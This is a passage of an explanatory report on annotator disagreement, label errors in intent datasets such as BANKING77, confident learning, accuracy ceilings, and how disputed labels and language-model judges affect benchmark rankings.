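| Both used the first pair's | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Both used the second pair's | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
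| One used each | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Different guidelines clearly lowered agreement on humanlikeness. For information content, agreement was already so low among workers with the same guidelines that different ones could hardly have lowered it further. The pattern isn't perfectly consistent among the other four pairs either, since workers who used the fifth and sixth pairs' guidelines agreed more on appropriateness across the two groups (0.57) than within either one (0.38 and 0.47). The crowdworker results are therefore weaker evidence than the researchers' own scores and recorded discussions, and all of those researchers were co-authors.

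The gap resembles the one in web search, where outsiders agreed with one another about a query's intent but not with the searcher. Lee and colleagues also mention SummEval, a collection of scored summaries. Experts agreed with one another and crowdworkers agreed reasonably well with one another, but the two groups' scores were uncorrelated. If a team in such a case reported only the agreement among its own annotators, readers could not detect the problem.

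### What a dataset should publish

Most of these problems are easy to detect if the builders release enough of their data:

- **Raw labels.** These should include the labels that the builders dropped before training. Anyone can apply a filter later, but nobody can undo one.
- **Annotator identifiers.** An anonymous code for each person is enough to show whether a disagreement comes from one harsh scorer or from many people, and whether two annotators use a scale differently.
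- **Agreement before and after filtering.** Each step needs its own figure, along with the number of labels and items removed. Readers also need the label frequencies, percentage agreement, the exact measure and weights, and a confidence interval. In Lee and colleagues' pilot, the interval was about ±0.1 with 50 items and ±0.05 with 400.
- **Repeats.** Some annotators should judge some items twice, to show how consistent they are with themselves.

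Lee and colleagues would also include the guidelines and a record of the discussions that produced them, so that outsiders can judge whether a rule makes sense. James also recommends evidence of validity, such as a comparison with an external reference, and for intent labels the obvious reference is the user.

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3* (2025) provides up to three individual scores for each pair of answers, each with a one- or two-sentence reason, so a user of the data can see, for example, that an overall −2 came from scores of −1, −3 and −2. However, the examples on its download page have no annotator identifiers. Anyone who recalculates agreement from these scores is also using labels that the builders selected partly for their similarity.

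## How many labels are wrong in intent classification datasets, and how are they found?

Measuring agreement requires at least two labels per message, but BANKING77, like many public intent datasets, provides only one. Researchers who suspect errors in such a dataset have to reread the messages themselves or use a program to flag labels that look wrong. Either way, they must decide what counts as wrong, which is difficult when the categories overlap.

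### Why intent categories produce errors

Ying and Thomas (2022), in *Label Errors in BANKING77*, began looking for errors because their own classifier did unexpectedly badly on several intents. In one case, it predicted the same intent for messages with 16 different labels. The training set includes these messages:

| Label in BANKING77 | Message |
|---|---|
| Card arrival | "How long will it take for me to get my card?" |
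| Card delivery estimate | "Can you tell me how long it takes for a new card to come?" |
| Pending transfer | "Can you tell me when my money transfer will go through" |
| Transfer timing | "How long am I to wait before the transfer gets to my account?" |
| Contactless not working | "how many days processing new card?" |
| Card not working | "How do I check security settings using the app?" |

The last two labels look like ordinary mistakes, but the first four are harder to judge. "Card arrival" is presumably for customers waiting for a card, and "card delivery estimate" for those who want to know how long delivery usually takes. Someone who asks "How long will it take for me to get my card?" could belong to either group. The two transfer categories seem to differ in the same way, by whether the customer has already sent the money. Annotators have to guess which category applies because, unlike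 a chatbot, they can't ask the customer.

Some messages leave out even more. One customer's message, "HOW LONG TO TAKE THE TIME TO SOLVE", is labelled "card not working" although it doesn't mention a card. ATIS, a collection of requests to an airline database that researchers have used since 1990, has similar cases, such as "American airlines leaving Phoenix", which doesn't specify whether the traveller wants flights, fares or something else. Preparing the data can also remove context. *Rationally Reappraising ATIS-based Dialogue Systems* (Niu and Penn, 2019) examined a version of ATIS in which a placeholder had replaced some rare words, so several test messages read only "What is UNK?"

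A message can also contain two requests. *Multi-View Zero-Shot Open Intent Induction from Dialogues* (2023) describes a customer in another banking dataset who wants to close a savings account and move the balance to a checking account. The dataset has one category for closing accounts and another for transfers, and both fit. *MULTI3NLU++* (2022) points out that a system that can detect only one intent will complete only part of such a request. *NLU++* (2022) avoids making annotators choose one category by building intents from smaller parts, such as "change" and "overdraft", which they can combine. This also lets them label a fragment like "The savings one".

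Other messages fit none of the categories. This was true of 2,325 messages (63%) in the dataset with the savings account request, many of them everyday conversation. Without a "none of these" option, annotators have to pick the nearest category, which may be how a question about security settings was labeled "card not working".

Messages from real users have all of these problems. For *HINT3* (2020), annotators labelled the first messages that users sent to three companies' chat systems over 15 days. They had a label for requests outside the list of intents, and the researchers had already merged intents that conflicted or were very similar. The annotators still agreed on only 73% to 80% of messages, without correction for chance. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to unclear criteria, which sometimes left a broad intent overlapping with a narrower one.

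Bihani and Rayz (2021) argue in *Fuzzy Classification of Multi-intent Utterances* that a message can belong to an intent to a greater or lesser degree. For example, "I want to open an account" could refer to a checking or savings account. Their system rates how well a message fits each intent as low, medium or high. But it derives these ratings from a classifier's scores, and they count a rating as accurate when it matches the original yes-or-no label. Their results therefore don't show whether people would agree with the "medium" ratings.

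### How confident learning finds suspicious labels

Rereading 10,000 messages is slow, so researchers often use a classifier to decide which ones to check. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a method that needs only the recorded labels and a classifier's predicted probabilities. It has four steps:

1. **Get out-of-sample probabilities.** Split the data into, say, ten parts, train a classifier on nine and have it predict the labels in the tenth. Repeat this until every message has probabilities from a classifier that never saw its label. A classifier that had seen the label might simply have memorized it.
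2. **Set a threshold for each class.** The threshold for a class is the average probability that the classifier gives to that class among the messages with that label.
3. **Count given labels against likely labels.** A message's likely label is the class whose probability reaches its threshold. If several classes do, the most probable one wins. If none does, the message stays out of the count.
4. **Estimate the errors, then prune or review.** Scale up the counts to cover the messages left out, which gives an estimated number of errors. Then delete the most suspicious messages or send them to a person.

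In symbols, the threshold for class $j$ is

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|} \sum_{x \in X_j} \hat{p}(j \mid x)$$

where $X_j$ is the set of messages labelled $j$ and $\hat{p}(j \mid x)$ is the predicted probability of $j$ for message $x$.

Suppose a dataset has ten messages, five labelled "arrival" and five labelled "estimate". The classifier gives the "arrival" messages probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.10 for their own label, so the threshold for "arrival" is the average, 0.72. It gives the "estimate" messages probabilities of 0.90, 0.85, 0.75, 0.45 and 0.05 for their own label, so the threshold for "estimate" is 0.60.

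The last "arrival" message has a 0.90 probability of being "estimate", which is above the 0.60 threshold, so it counts as a likely "estimate". The last "estimate" message has a 0.95 probability of being "arrival" and counts as a likely "arrival". For the "estimate" message with 0.45, the classifier leans towards "arrival" with a probability of 0.55, but neither class reaches its threshold.

| Given label | Likely "arrival" | Likely "estimate" | Not counted |
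|---|---|---|---|
| "Arrival" | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| "Estimate" | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The second row covers only four of its five messages, so scaling its counts by 5/4 gives 1.25 and 3.75. The estimate is therefore 1 + 1.25 = 2.25 errors among the ten labels.

Without the thresholds, the method would flag every message on which the classifier disagrees with the label, including the 0.45 message. The thresholds also allow for classifiers that are more confident about some classes than others. If a classifier tends to give "arrival" high probabilities, the threshold for "arrival" rises.

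### When confident learning goes wrong

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every error exactly under certain conditions, even if the probabilities are somewhat off. The proof assumes that each item has one true label and that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class. MIT's lecture on the method, *Label Errors* (2024), adds that it can fail on very hard examples, with an unsuitable classifier, or when about 70% or more of the labels are wrong. Intent data can violate the proof's assumptions even in less extreme cases.

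Suppose 100 customers send identical messages about a new card. Seventy are waiting for one and 30 want a general estimate, and annotators label all of them correctly. The best any classifier can do is give every message a probability of 0.7 for "arrival" and 0.3 for "estimate". If the dataset contains no other messages, these probabilities are also the thresholds. Every message reaches both thresholds, so the method chooses "arrival", the more probable label, and flags all 30 "estimate" labels even though they are correct. Deleting those examples would leave only messages from customers who are waiting for a card.

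The method can also miss errors that annotators make consistently. Suppose they label 90 of 100 questions about a new card's status as "lost or stolen card" and label the other ten correctly. Each time the classifier trains on nine-tenths of the data, most of these questions have the wrong label, so it learns to predict that label. The method then misses the 90 errors and may flag the ten correct labels instead.

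Confident learning is therefore best at finding isolated mistakes, such as the processing-time question labeled "contactless not working". *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) similarly suggests that random human errors are probably easy to fix, while errors on messages that people struggle to classify are harder to fix.

### How many BANKING77 labels are wrong?

Ying and Thomas applied confident learning to BANKING77's 10,003 training messages and flagged 965 as suspicious, from 75 of the 77 intents. They also converted each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists with cosine similarity, where 1 is the maximum. Pairs with a similarity above 0.85 but different labels led them to another set of 590 suspicious messages.

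Only 127 messages were in both sets. If the methods had flagged messages independently, the overlap would have been about 57, so they agree more than chance would predict, but not by much. They suggested the same correct label for only 80 of the 127. Some disagreement is expected, because a pair of conflicting labels doesn't show which one is wrong, or whether both are reasonable.

Together the two methods flagged 1,428 messages, or 14% of the training set. The claim that over 1,400 BANKING77 labels may be wrong comes from this count. Ying and Thomas had read some messages at the start but had not checked the flagged ones by hand, so the 14% is not a measured error rate. They planned a full manual check as future work.

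Ying and Thomas then trained one classifier on the full data and another on the data without the flagged messages. The F1 score was 0.878 for the first and 0.920 for the second. F1 combines the share of a classifier's predictions for an intent that are right with the share of that intent's messages it finds. Ying and Thomas report a 4.5% improvement, but the increase relative to the first score is 4.8%.

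The higher accuracy after removing the flagged messages doesn't establish that their labels were harming the classifier. The researchers tested each version by five-fold cross-validation on its own data, so the flagged messages were missing from the test portions as well as the training portions. This can raise the score even if the classifier learns nothing new. Accuracy was 88.2% on the full data, or about 1,180 mistakes, and 92.4% on the trimmed data, or about 650. An unchanged classifier would show the same improvement if about 530 of its original mistakes were among the 1,428 deleted messages. That is quite plausible, since confident learning mainly flags messages for which a classifier's prediction differs from the label.

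A fairer test would clean only the training data. *How DDAIR you?* (Castillo-López, Lombard and colleagues, 2026) did something close to this with training messages written by a language model. The researchers flagged a message if it was closer in meaning to the examples of another intent than to those of its own. When the classifier had two real examples per BANKING77 intent, deleting the flagged messages written by Mistral 7B lowered F1 from 56.6 to between 48.4 and 51.1, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. Having the model rewrite them instead raised F1 slightly. Deletion did help on a collection of hospital-reception dialogues, where far more of the messages were ambiguous. The BANKING77 result shows that removing suspicious messages doesn't always improve a classifier. It may not apply to the full dataset, though, because losing training messages can do more harm than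 keeping ambiguous ones when there are so few real examples.

### How many flagged labels do people confirm?

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reports how crowdworkers checked labels that confident learning had flagged in ten well-known datasets. Five workers saw each item and chose the given label, the classifier's suggestion, both or neither. On average across the datasets, they confirmed 51% of the flagged labels as errors. The share ranged from 15% for handwritten digits to 90% for audio clips. In the three text datasets, it was 55% for film reviews, 73% for Amazon reviews and 88% for newsgroup posts.

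"Confirmed" is used loosely here, since it also covers items for which the workers reached no majority and items for which most of them said that both labels fit. In the three text datasets, workers checked 2,403 flagged items, and a majority chose the classifier's suggested label for only 497 of them (21%). In most cases, replacing the flagged label with the classifier's suggestion would therefore have gone against the workers' judgment or had no clear judgment to support it.

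None of the ten datasets is about intent, so these rates are only a rough guide to BANKING77. If people confirmed 51% of its 965 confident learning flags, about 490 labels would be wrong, or 5% of the training set. At the rates for the text datasets, the share would be 5% to 8%. These estimates leave out any errors that only the similarity search flagged and any that neither method flagged.

Confident learning can miss more errors than it catches. Experts reviewed a sample of the images it had not flagged in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and judged 16% of them mislabelled. Northcutt and colleagues concluded that ImageNet's error rate was closer to 20% than to the 6% they had first reported. But in more than half of those missed cases, the given label and another label were both right. Intent categories overlap too, so intent datasets probably also contain many labels that are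 correct but incomplete.

Error rates may be lower where labels record clear facts. Niu and Penn checked the slot labels in ATIS by hand, but not the intent labels. Slot labels mark details such as the departure city. In "All flights before 10 am Boston Denver", for example, "Denver" was labeled as a departure city instead of an arrival city. They found mistakes in 1.1% of the slots in the training set and 2.3% in the test set. About half of the test set's problems came from the placeholder for rare words.

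### Scores on BANKING77 in 2026

Researchers usually report BANKING77 accuracy on a separate test set of 3,080 messages, which Ying and Thomas did not examine. *DeepOpen* (Song, Naseem and Yuan, October 2026) reported 94.12%, or 2,899 correct answers, in the best of three training runs, which averaged 94.04%. The highest score in its comparison was 94.94%, from an earlier system. Progress among specialized classifiers has been slow, since Casanueva and colleagues had already reached 93.66% when they introduced the dataset in 2020. The comparison did not include any current frontier models.

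A 94% score would be unlikely if 14% of the test labels were wrong at random, because even a perfect classifier would then match only about 86% of them. That error rate would mean 431 wrong labels, but the best run's predictions differed from only 181 labels. The classifier would have had to reproduce at least 250 of the wrong labels, which it could do only if they followed a pattern it had learned from the training data. So either far fewer than 14% of the test labels are wrong, or many of the errors are systematic, and the score alone doesn't show which.

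If the true error rate is nearer 5%, about 154 test labels are wrong. These could account for most of the 181 disagreements, or for few of them if the classifier has learned the same mistakes. Someone would have to read the 181 messages to find out how often the classifier gave a good answer. Until then, small differences between models are hard to interpret, and Song and colleagues' three runs differed by only five messages.

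Their results on CLINC150 suggest that overlap matters more than the number of categories. That dataset has 150 intents spread over ten areas of life, nearly twice as many intents as BANKING77, yet their system reached 98.02% on it. The comparison is imperfect, because that system combined four classifiers while the BANKING77 system used one.

### When the guidelines cause the errors

Careful annotators can also produce wrong labels by following instructions to label the wrong thing. In *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Natural Language Understanding*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examine three datasets of social media posts and argue that stance and sentiment labels should describe what the person who wrote the post thinks. The original annotators saw only one post for each label, which may not show what the writer thinks.

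Three of the paper's authors relabelled a sample using two more posts by the same user, and judged many of the original labels wrong:

| Dataset | Posts relabelled | Original labels judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stance on issues such as feminism and climate change | 491 | 31.7% |
| Sentiment towards a topic | 120 | 23.3% |
| Hate speech | 76 | 48.7% |

Xiao and colleagues argue that error rates above 20% probably come from the annotation guidelines, not from careless annotators. The best example is the hashtag #repealthe8th, which refers to an amendment to the Irish constitution that restricted abortion. People who used it generally wanted abortion to be legal, but annotators labelled many of these posts "against" legalization. Confident learning would probably miss this mistake, because a classifier would learn that the hashtag means "against". The annotators may also have lacked background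 knowledge, since someone who knew Irish politics could have labelled those posts correctly without seeing anything else the user wrote.

The percentages don't describe the datasets as a whole. The hate speech sample contains only posts on which the original annotators had disagreed, so a high error rate is unsurprising. The other samples depended on which posts were still online. The new labels also come from third parties, since nobody asked the users what they thought. This relabeling relies on the assumption that a person's view stays the same from one post to another.

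GPT-4o matched 92% of the new stance labels when it saw the same three posts as the annotators, and 69% when it saw only the original post. The extra posts help to predict the new labels, but the annotators had used those posts to choose the labels, so the result doesn't show that the labels match the users' real views.

Some of the corrections are doubtful. One post about Amazon's Prime Day sale reads like a news headline and promises deals to rival Black Friday. The researchers changed its label from "negative" to "positive" because the user's other two posts also described the sale favourably. But those posts read like headlines too, and someone who shares shopping news may have no feelings about the sale. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) warns that relabelling can introduce new errors.

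## What can a score mean when the test labels are disputed?

An accuracy score is the share of test items on which a model matches the recorded label. If each label is one annotator's choice, and other competent annotators would often have chosen differently, no model can be expected to match every label. A score of 80% might then be close to the best possible or well short of it, depending on how evenly annotators are split on each item.

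### The highest accuracy a model can reach

Suppose a test set contains pairs of chatbot answers, with one annotator's choice recorded for each pair. Let $p$ be the share of annotators who would choose the more popular answer, so $p$ is at least 0.5. A model can't tell whose choice the test set contains, so it does best by always picking the more popular answer, which matches the label with probability $p$. As in the example of the 60/40 split, the chance that two annotators agree is

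$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Researchers can measure the agreement $a$ by having two people label each pair. If every pair is equally disputed, rearranging the formula gives the highest possible accuracy:

$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

For 73% agreement, $\sqrt{0.46}$ is about 0.68, so the ceiling is 84%.

Now suppose that annotators are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. They agree on all of the first group and half of the second, so 73% agreement means that 54% of pairs are evenly split. The best possible model matches every label in the unanimous 46% and half of the others, so it also scores 73%.

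| | Every pair equally disputed | 46% unanimous, 54% evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two annotators | 73% | 73% |
| Ceiling against one annotator's label | 84% | 73% |
| Ceiling against the majority of three | 93% | 73% |

The last row shows that majority votes raise the ceiling only on items that have a majority to find.

Every other mixture of two-way items with 73% agreement has a ceiling between 73% and 84%. Let $d = 2p - 1$, which runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous pair. The ceiling is $(1 + \text{mean of } d)/2$ and the agreement is $(1 + \text{mean of } d^2)/2$. Since $d$ is at most 1, $d^2$ is at most $d$, so the ceiling is at least as high as the agreement.

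The ceiling on a model's score is therefore at least as high as human agreement, although many researchers treat the two as equal. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found this belief in papers, university lectures and textbook slides, even though an earlier review had listed 20 systems that scored above human agreement. A model can score higher because a comparison between two annotators includes both people's inconsistencies, while a comparison between a consistent model and an annotator includes only one person's.

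In the simplest simulation, two artificial annotators labelled items partly at random, and a model learned from 1,000 of those labels. The model's kappa with the annotators averaged about 0.35, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.16. The model could also have the higher kappa when the two annotators had different thresholds for a "yes". Its kappa was lower than theirs when it lacked too much of the information they used, which may be why models trailed human agreement for so long.

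*Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) used a language model to label whether chatbots had given in to a user's challenge. In a check on 30 items, the model's kappa with human annotators was 0.405 to 0.469, compared with 0.395 between two humans. With so few items, the difference could easily be chance.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI trained InstructGPT on people's rankings of its answers. The labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group agreed 77.3% of the time. If these were all two-way choices, the highest accuracy a model could achieve in predicting a labeller's choice would be between 73% and 84% for the first group and between 77% and 87% for the second. A reward model that matched 75% of the first group's choices could therefore be near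 its limit or as much as 9 points below it.

Collecting three labels per pair wouldn't narrow the range, because for two-way choices the rate at which two annotators agree already determines how often three do. Four labels would help. With 73% agreement between two annotators, four would split two against two on 11% of pairs if all pairs are equally disputed, but on 20% if annotators in general are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest.

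The ceiling on a model's score is simpler when each item has a right answer. *TamilEOT* (2026) is a dataset for detecting whether a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished their turn. One listener checked 197 clips, and from the results the paper estimates that 97.1% of the test labels are correct. A model that doesn't reproduce the labeling mistakes can therefore score at most about 97.1%. The best model scored 86.1%, so wrong labels weren't what limited its score. The estimate itself depends on the listener, who misjudged three of the clips.

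For measures without a simple formula, researchers can simulate annotators to see what score a perfect system would get. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) did this for the detection of controversial topics and concluded that a commonly used dataset was exhausted. It warns that a classifier that outscores a reasonable model of a human may just be learning noise. Simulations by Richie and colleagues show that such a classifier may instead be better than the human, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone.

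### The magic barrier for ratings

Recommender researchers call the equivalent limit for ratings the magic barrier. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* defines it as the lowest error that can be expected from any recommendation algorithm. Because a person's ratings of the same film vary, even a recommender that predicts their average rating for it exactly will miss some individual ratings.

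Tests of recommenders often use the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between predictions and ratings. As Jasberg and Sizov (2017) explain in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, a perfect recommender by this measure predicts the average rating that a person would give a film over many repetitions. The error that remains is

$$B = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma_i^2}$$

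where $N$ is the number of ratings and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of rating $i$ around the person's average.

Researchers can estimate the barrier $B$ by asking people to rate the same films again. If the noise in the two ratings is independent and equally large, the squared difference between them averages $2B^2$, so $B$ is the root-mean-square difference divided by $\sqrt{2}$. In Amatriain and colleagues' film study, where the differences ranged from 0.557 to 0.816 stars, the barrier would be about 0.39 to 0.58 stars. Using the re-rating difference itself as the limit would set it 41% too high because that difference includes noise from both ratings. Human agreement sets the accuracy ceiling too low for the same reason. People's memory of their first ratings can make the estimated barrier too low, and changes in their tastes can make it too high.

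Jasberg and Sizov also tested whether the same noise could change which recommender looks best. They computed the errors of three artificial recommenders each time people rated a set of film trailers. Three different rankings were possible depending on the round, and the perfect recommender came second in one of them.

How often a worse recommender beats a better one by chance depends on the size of the test. Suppose ratings vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 stars, recommender A predicts every average exactly, and recommender B is always off by 0.1 stars. Their expected errors are 0.50 and 0.51. With 100 ratings, B would beat A about 16% of the time. With 1,000 ratings, B would win less than once in a thousand tests. Recommenders close to the barrier are therefore hard to tell apart in small tests, but enough data can separate them, though users may not notice the difference.

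### Do disputed labels change which system wins?

Random label errors move scores closer together without changing their expected order. If a fraction $e$ of binary labels are wrong at random, a system with true accuracy $A$ scores $e + (1 - 2e)A$ on average. With 10% of labels wrong, systems that are right 90% and 85% of the time score 82% and 78%, so the gap between them shrinks from five points to four.

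The order can reverse if one system has learned the annotators' mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 two-way labels are wrong, and system Y reproduces 60 of those errors while system X reproduces only 10:

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 900 correctly labelled items | 810 | 792 |
| Right answers on the 100 mislabelled items | 90 | 40 |
| True accuracy | 90.0% | 83.2% |
| Score against the recorded labels | 82.0% | 85.2% |

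Northcutt and colleagues found signs of this pattern among 34 image classifiers tested on ImageNet. They looked only at mislabelled images for which crowdworkers had agreed on a different label. A large model, NASNet, ranked first against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones, while a much smaller model, ResNet-18, went from last to first. The researchers suggest that larger models learn systematic labelling errors more readily, or that developers chose the larger models' designs because they scored well on the flawed labels.

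Part of the reversal may come from how the researchers selected the images. They used a ResNet-50 classifier to flag suspicious ImageNet labels, and counted a label as correctable only if workers preferred that classifier's suggestion. This gives ResNet-50, and probably the smaller ResNet-18, an advantage on the corrected labels. On CIFAR-10, another image dataset, the researchers flagged labels with a VGG classifier and saw a similar reversal in which a VGG model gained.

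Correcting or removing the label errors in the full ImageNet test set left the model rankings largely unchanged. Correctable images made up only 2.9% of the test set used for this comparison. The researchers then raised that share by deleting correctly labelled images at random. When it reached 9%, an increase of about 6 percentage points, ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on corrected labels. On CIFAR-10, an increase of about 5 points was enough to reverse the ranking of two models. These thresholds assume that any additional errors would resemble the ones already found.

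Researchers have tested the stability of rankings of search systems by replacing the people who judge the results. They usually compare the old and new rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the order is identical and −1 if it is reversed. Without ties, a tau of 0.9 means that 5% of the pairs of systems have switched order.

In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had eight academic search researchers re-judge results for 43 queries from a TREC test. Many queries were ambiguous, such as "dog day afternoon meaning", which could refer to the phrase or the film. On a four-grade scale, kappa between the new and original judgements was only 0.11 to 0.19. Yet the ranking of search systems barely changed, with a tau of 0.88 using only the new judgements and 0.90 using a mixture of old and new. Voorhees had found a similar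 value, 0.89, on older collections with longer descriptions of what the searcher wanted.

The rankings can be this stable partly because each system's score averages over many queries and results. Tau also counts pairs that are far apart in quality, which rarely swap. With 15 systems there are 105 pairs, so a tau of 0.9 allows about five swaps, and all five could involve the top few systems, which developers most want to compare. BANKING77 classifiers less than a percentage point apart could also swap ranks under different labels.

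The systems that moved most in Parry and colleagues' study used large language models or were trained on their output. Some systems based on GPT-4o fell significantly when they reordered the results of a simple keyword search. The researchers think these falls more likely came from the models' sensitivity to the order in which they received the results than from a fit to the original judges' interpretations. But they warn that years of reusing the same test may have produced such a fit in newer systems, as with system Y.

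Parry and colleagues also ranked results by the new judges' average grades and scored that ranking against the original labels, as they would a search system's. It reached 0.81 on nDCG@10, a measure of the first ten results on which 1 is a perfect order. The leading automatic systems scored 0.78 to 0.80. The researchers suggest treating 0.81 as a practical upper bound, since a higher score might reflect overfitting. But it can't be a strict ceiling, because a system that predicts what most judges want could legitimately do better than the average of two people.

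Other studies have found much less stable rankings. In *NormasTCU*, Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026) asked four auditors at Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts to judge documents for 46 legal queries, then ranked 15 search systems by each auditor's judgements. On nDCG@10, two auditors' rankings had a tau of 0.92 and 0.94 with the ranking from the pooled judgements, while the other two had a tau of only 0.54. On recall, here the share of all relevant documents that appear in the first ten results, the lowest tau was 0.16.

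Some of this instability probably comes from missing labels. The two auditors with the low figures left 87 and 99 of the 812 query–document pairs unjudged. There were also only about 6.5 relevant documents per query, so one changed or missing judgement could shift recall considerably. Relying on a single assessor, even an expert, is risky in small specialized tests like this one.

The choice of documents can matter as much as the choice of judge. *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements* (Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson, 2011) ranked systems twice, once using the relevant documents that assessors had judged early and once using those they had judged late. The rank correlation (tau) between the two rankings was only 0.40 to 0.70 across eight collections. Assessors change their standards over time, and they judged the two documents differently in 15%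 to 19% of near-duplicate pairs in which they had marked at least one relevant. But in the older collections the early and late documents also came from different news sources, so the low tau can't be attributed to changing standards alone.

### When the judge is a language model

Many chatbot benchmarks use a language model as the judge. If people disagree about which answer is better, a judge that always names a winner makes the result look more certain than it is. Zhang and colleagues ran a widely used judging prompt on pairs of answers that people had already compared. The table shows how often the judge named a winner instead of calling a tie.

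| Human judgements | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| A winner that no annotator voted against | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly ties | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge named a winner about as often for pairs that divided annotators (73.8%) as for pairs with high agreement (73.1%), so a developer couldn't use the judge's ties to find the disputed pairs. The judge called more ties when most annotators had called a tie, which suggests that it could recognize answers of similar quality but not answers that divide people.

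Zhang and colleagues argue that an ideal judge would call a tie when preferences are likely to diverge. Whether a tie is the right call depends on what the benchmark is for. If three of four annotators prefer the long necklace answer, naming it the winner correctly predicts the majority preference. But it is misleading if the benchmark counts that win the same as a unanimous one.

The judge also favored particular ways of handling disputed requests. When annotators disagreed about a pair in which one answer complied with a potentially harmful request and the other refused, it chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. In a separate test on underspecified requests, it gave answers that covered several interpretations an average of 8.48 out of 10, and clarifying questions 6.94. A chatbot trained to ask such questions would therefore lose points, even if users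 liked them.

To see whether this affected an existing benchmark, Zhang and colleagues audited WildBench, which takes its prompts from real conversations with chatbots. They used a model trained on annotators' disagreements to rank the prompts by how divisive the answers were likely to be, then read the top 50. For 21 of them, some answers complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying answer every time. Another eight prompts were underspecified. At least one chatbot asked for clarification in six of these, and that answer lost in five of the six.

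Five losses out of six is weak evidence on its own, since a judge that picked at random would produce at least that many about 11% of the time. The prompts also came from the most divisive 5%, so the audit doesn't show how much WildBench's overall rankings would change. But it points to a problem with any test that scores a single reply. Asking who the necklace is for is useful mainly because it can lead to a better answer, and such a test ends before the user can respond.

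Tests of newer judges mostly measure whether they are right, not whether they notice that people disagree. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared the judge JEV with GPT-6 and had a person re-judge the items where the two disagreed. On 350 items from the benchmark JudgeBench, GPT-6 led by 14.6 percentage points according to the original labels and by 16.0 according to the person. The person sided with GPT-6 on 57 disputed items and with JEV on one, and was undecided on 11. The disputed labels had slightly understated the better judge's lead. Most of these items involved reasoning, code or mathematics, where there is usually a right answer, so the result may not apply to questions of taste.

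When the judges are closer in quality, the disputed items can matter more. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested models that check whether sources support a research report's claims. Their ranking changed on the items where they disagreed, and none reliably matched the human verdict there. The test used only one document, so the ranking might differ for other reports.

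A judge with a stable overall score can still be unreliable on individual items. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges, including GPT-5.5, on records of AI agents using computers. Running the same judge again on the same record flipped 6% to 9% of its verdicts but barely changed its overall accuracy. Flips in opposite directions largely cancel out when a benchmark averages thousands of verdicts, but not when a developer uses each verdict as a training label.

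## Which ways of collecting labels reduce disagreement?

Dataset builders can prevent some disputes over labels by telling annotators clearly whether to report their own views or apply a rule that someone else has written. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call these the descriptive and prescriptive approaches, and criticize most datasets for committing to neither. With a common question like "Which answer is more helpful?", annotators can't tell whether to report their own taste, guess the user's, or apply a standard that the builder has in mind.

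Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20. All three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, but each group had different instructions.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
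| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not reduce disagreement. Annotators who received it disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave their personal view, so they probably fell back on their own opinions. Label imbalance doesn't explain the rise in agreement to 0.78, since the figures imply that the rarer label made up roughly a fifth of the total in every group.

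Labeling hate speech differs from labeling intent, because a social media company can decide what its policy forbids and annotators can check a post against it. No policy determines whether the person asking about a necklace wanted 53 words or 356. If a builder wrote the rule "prefer the shorter answer if both are correct", annotators would agree almost perfectly, but their labels would be wrong for the user with a month to plan. The kappa of 0.78 shows that people followed the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is right. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) retells a story about researchers who sorted television programmes by violence. Their strict scheme produced high agreement, but it put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

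An advantage of a written rule is that outsiders can read it and object to it. It also makes disagreement easier to interpret, because either someone misapplied the rule or the rule has a gap. Collecting people's own views can be expensive. Röttger and colleagues point out that representing a population's views of an item takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators, which few dataset projects can afford.

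### Stating the criterion and the context

Builders can also give each comparison its own criterion. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) did this for 3,725 pairs of AI outputs, including text, images, video and audio. Annotators wrote a one-sentence criterion for comparing two outputs, and three people then chose a winner or a tie on that criterion alone. The necklace pair could appear twice in such a dataset, with the long answer winning on "covers more considerations" and the short one on "gets to the point".

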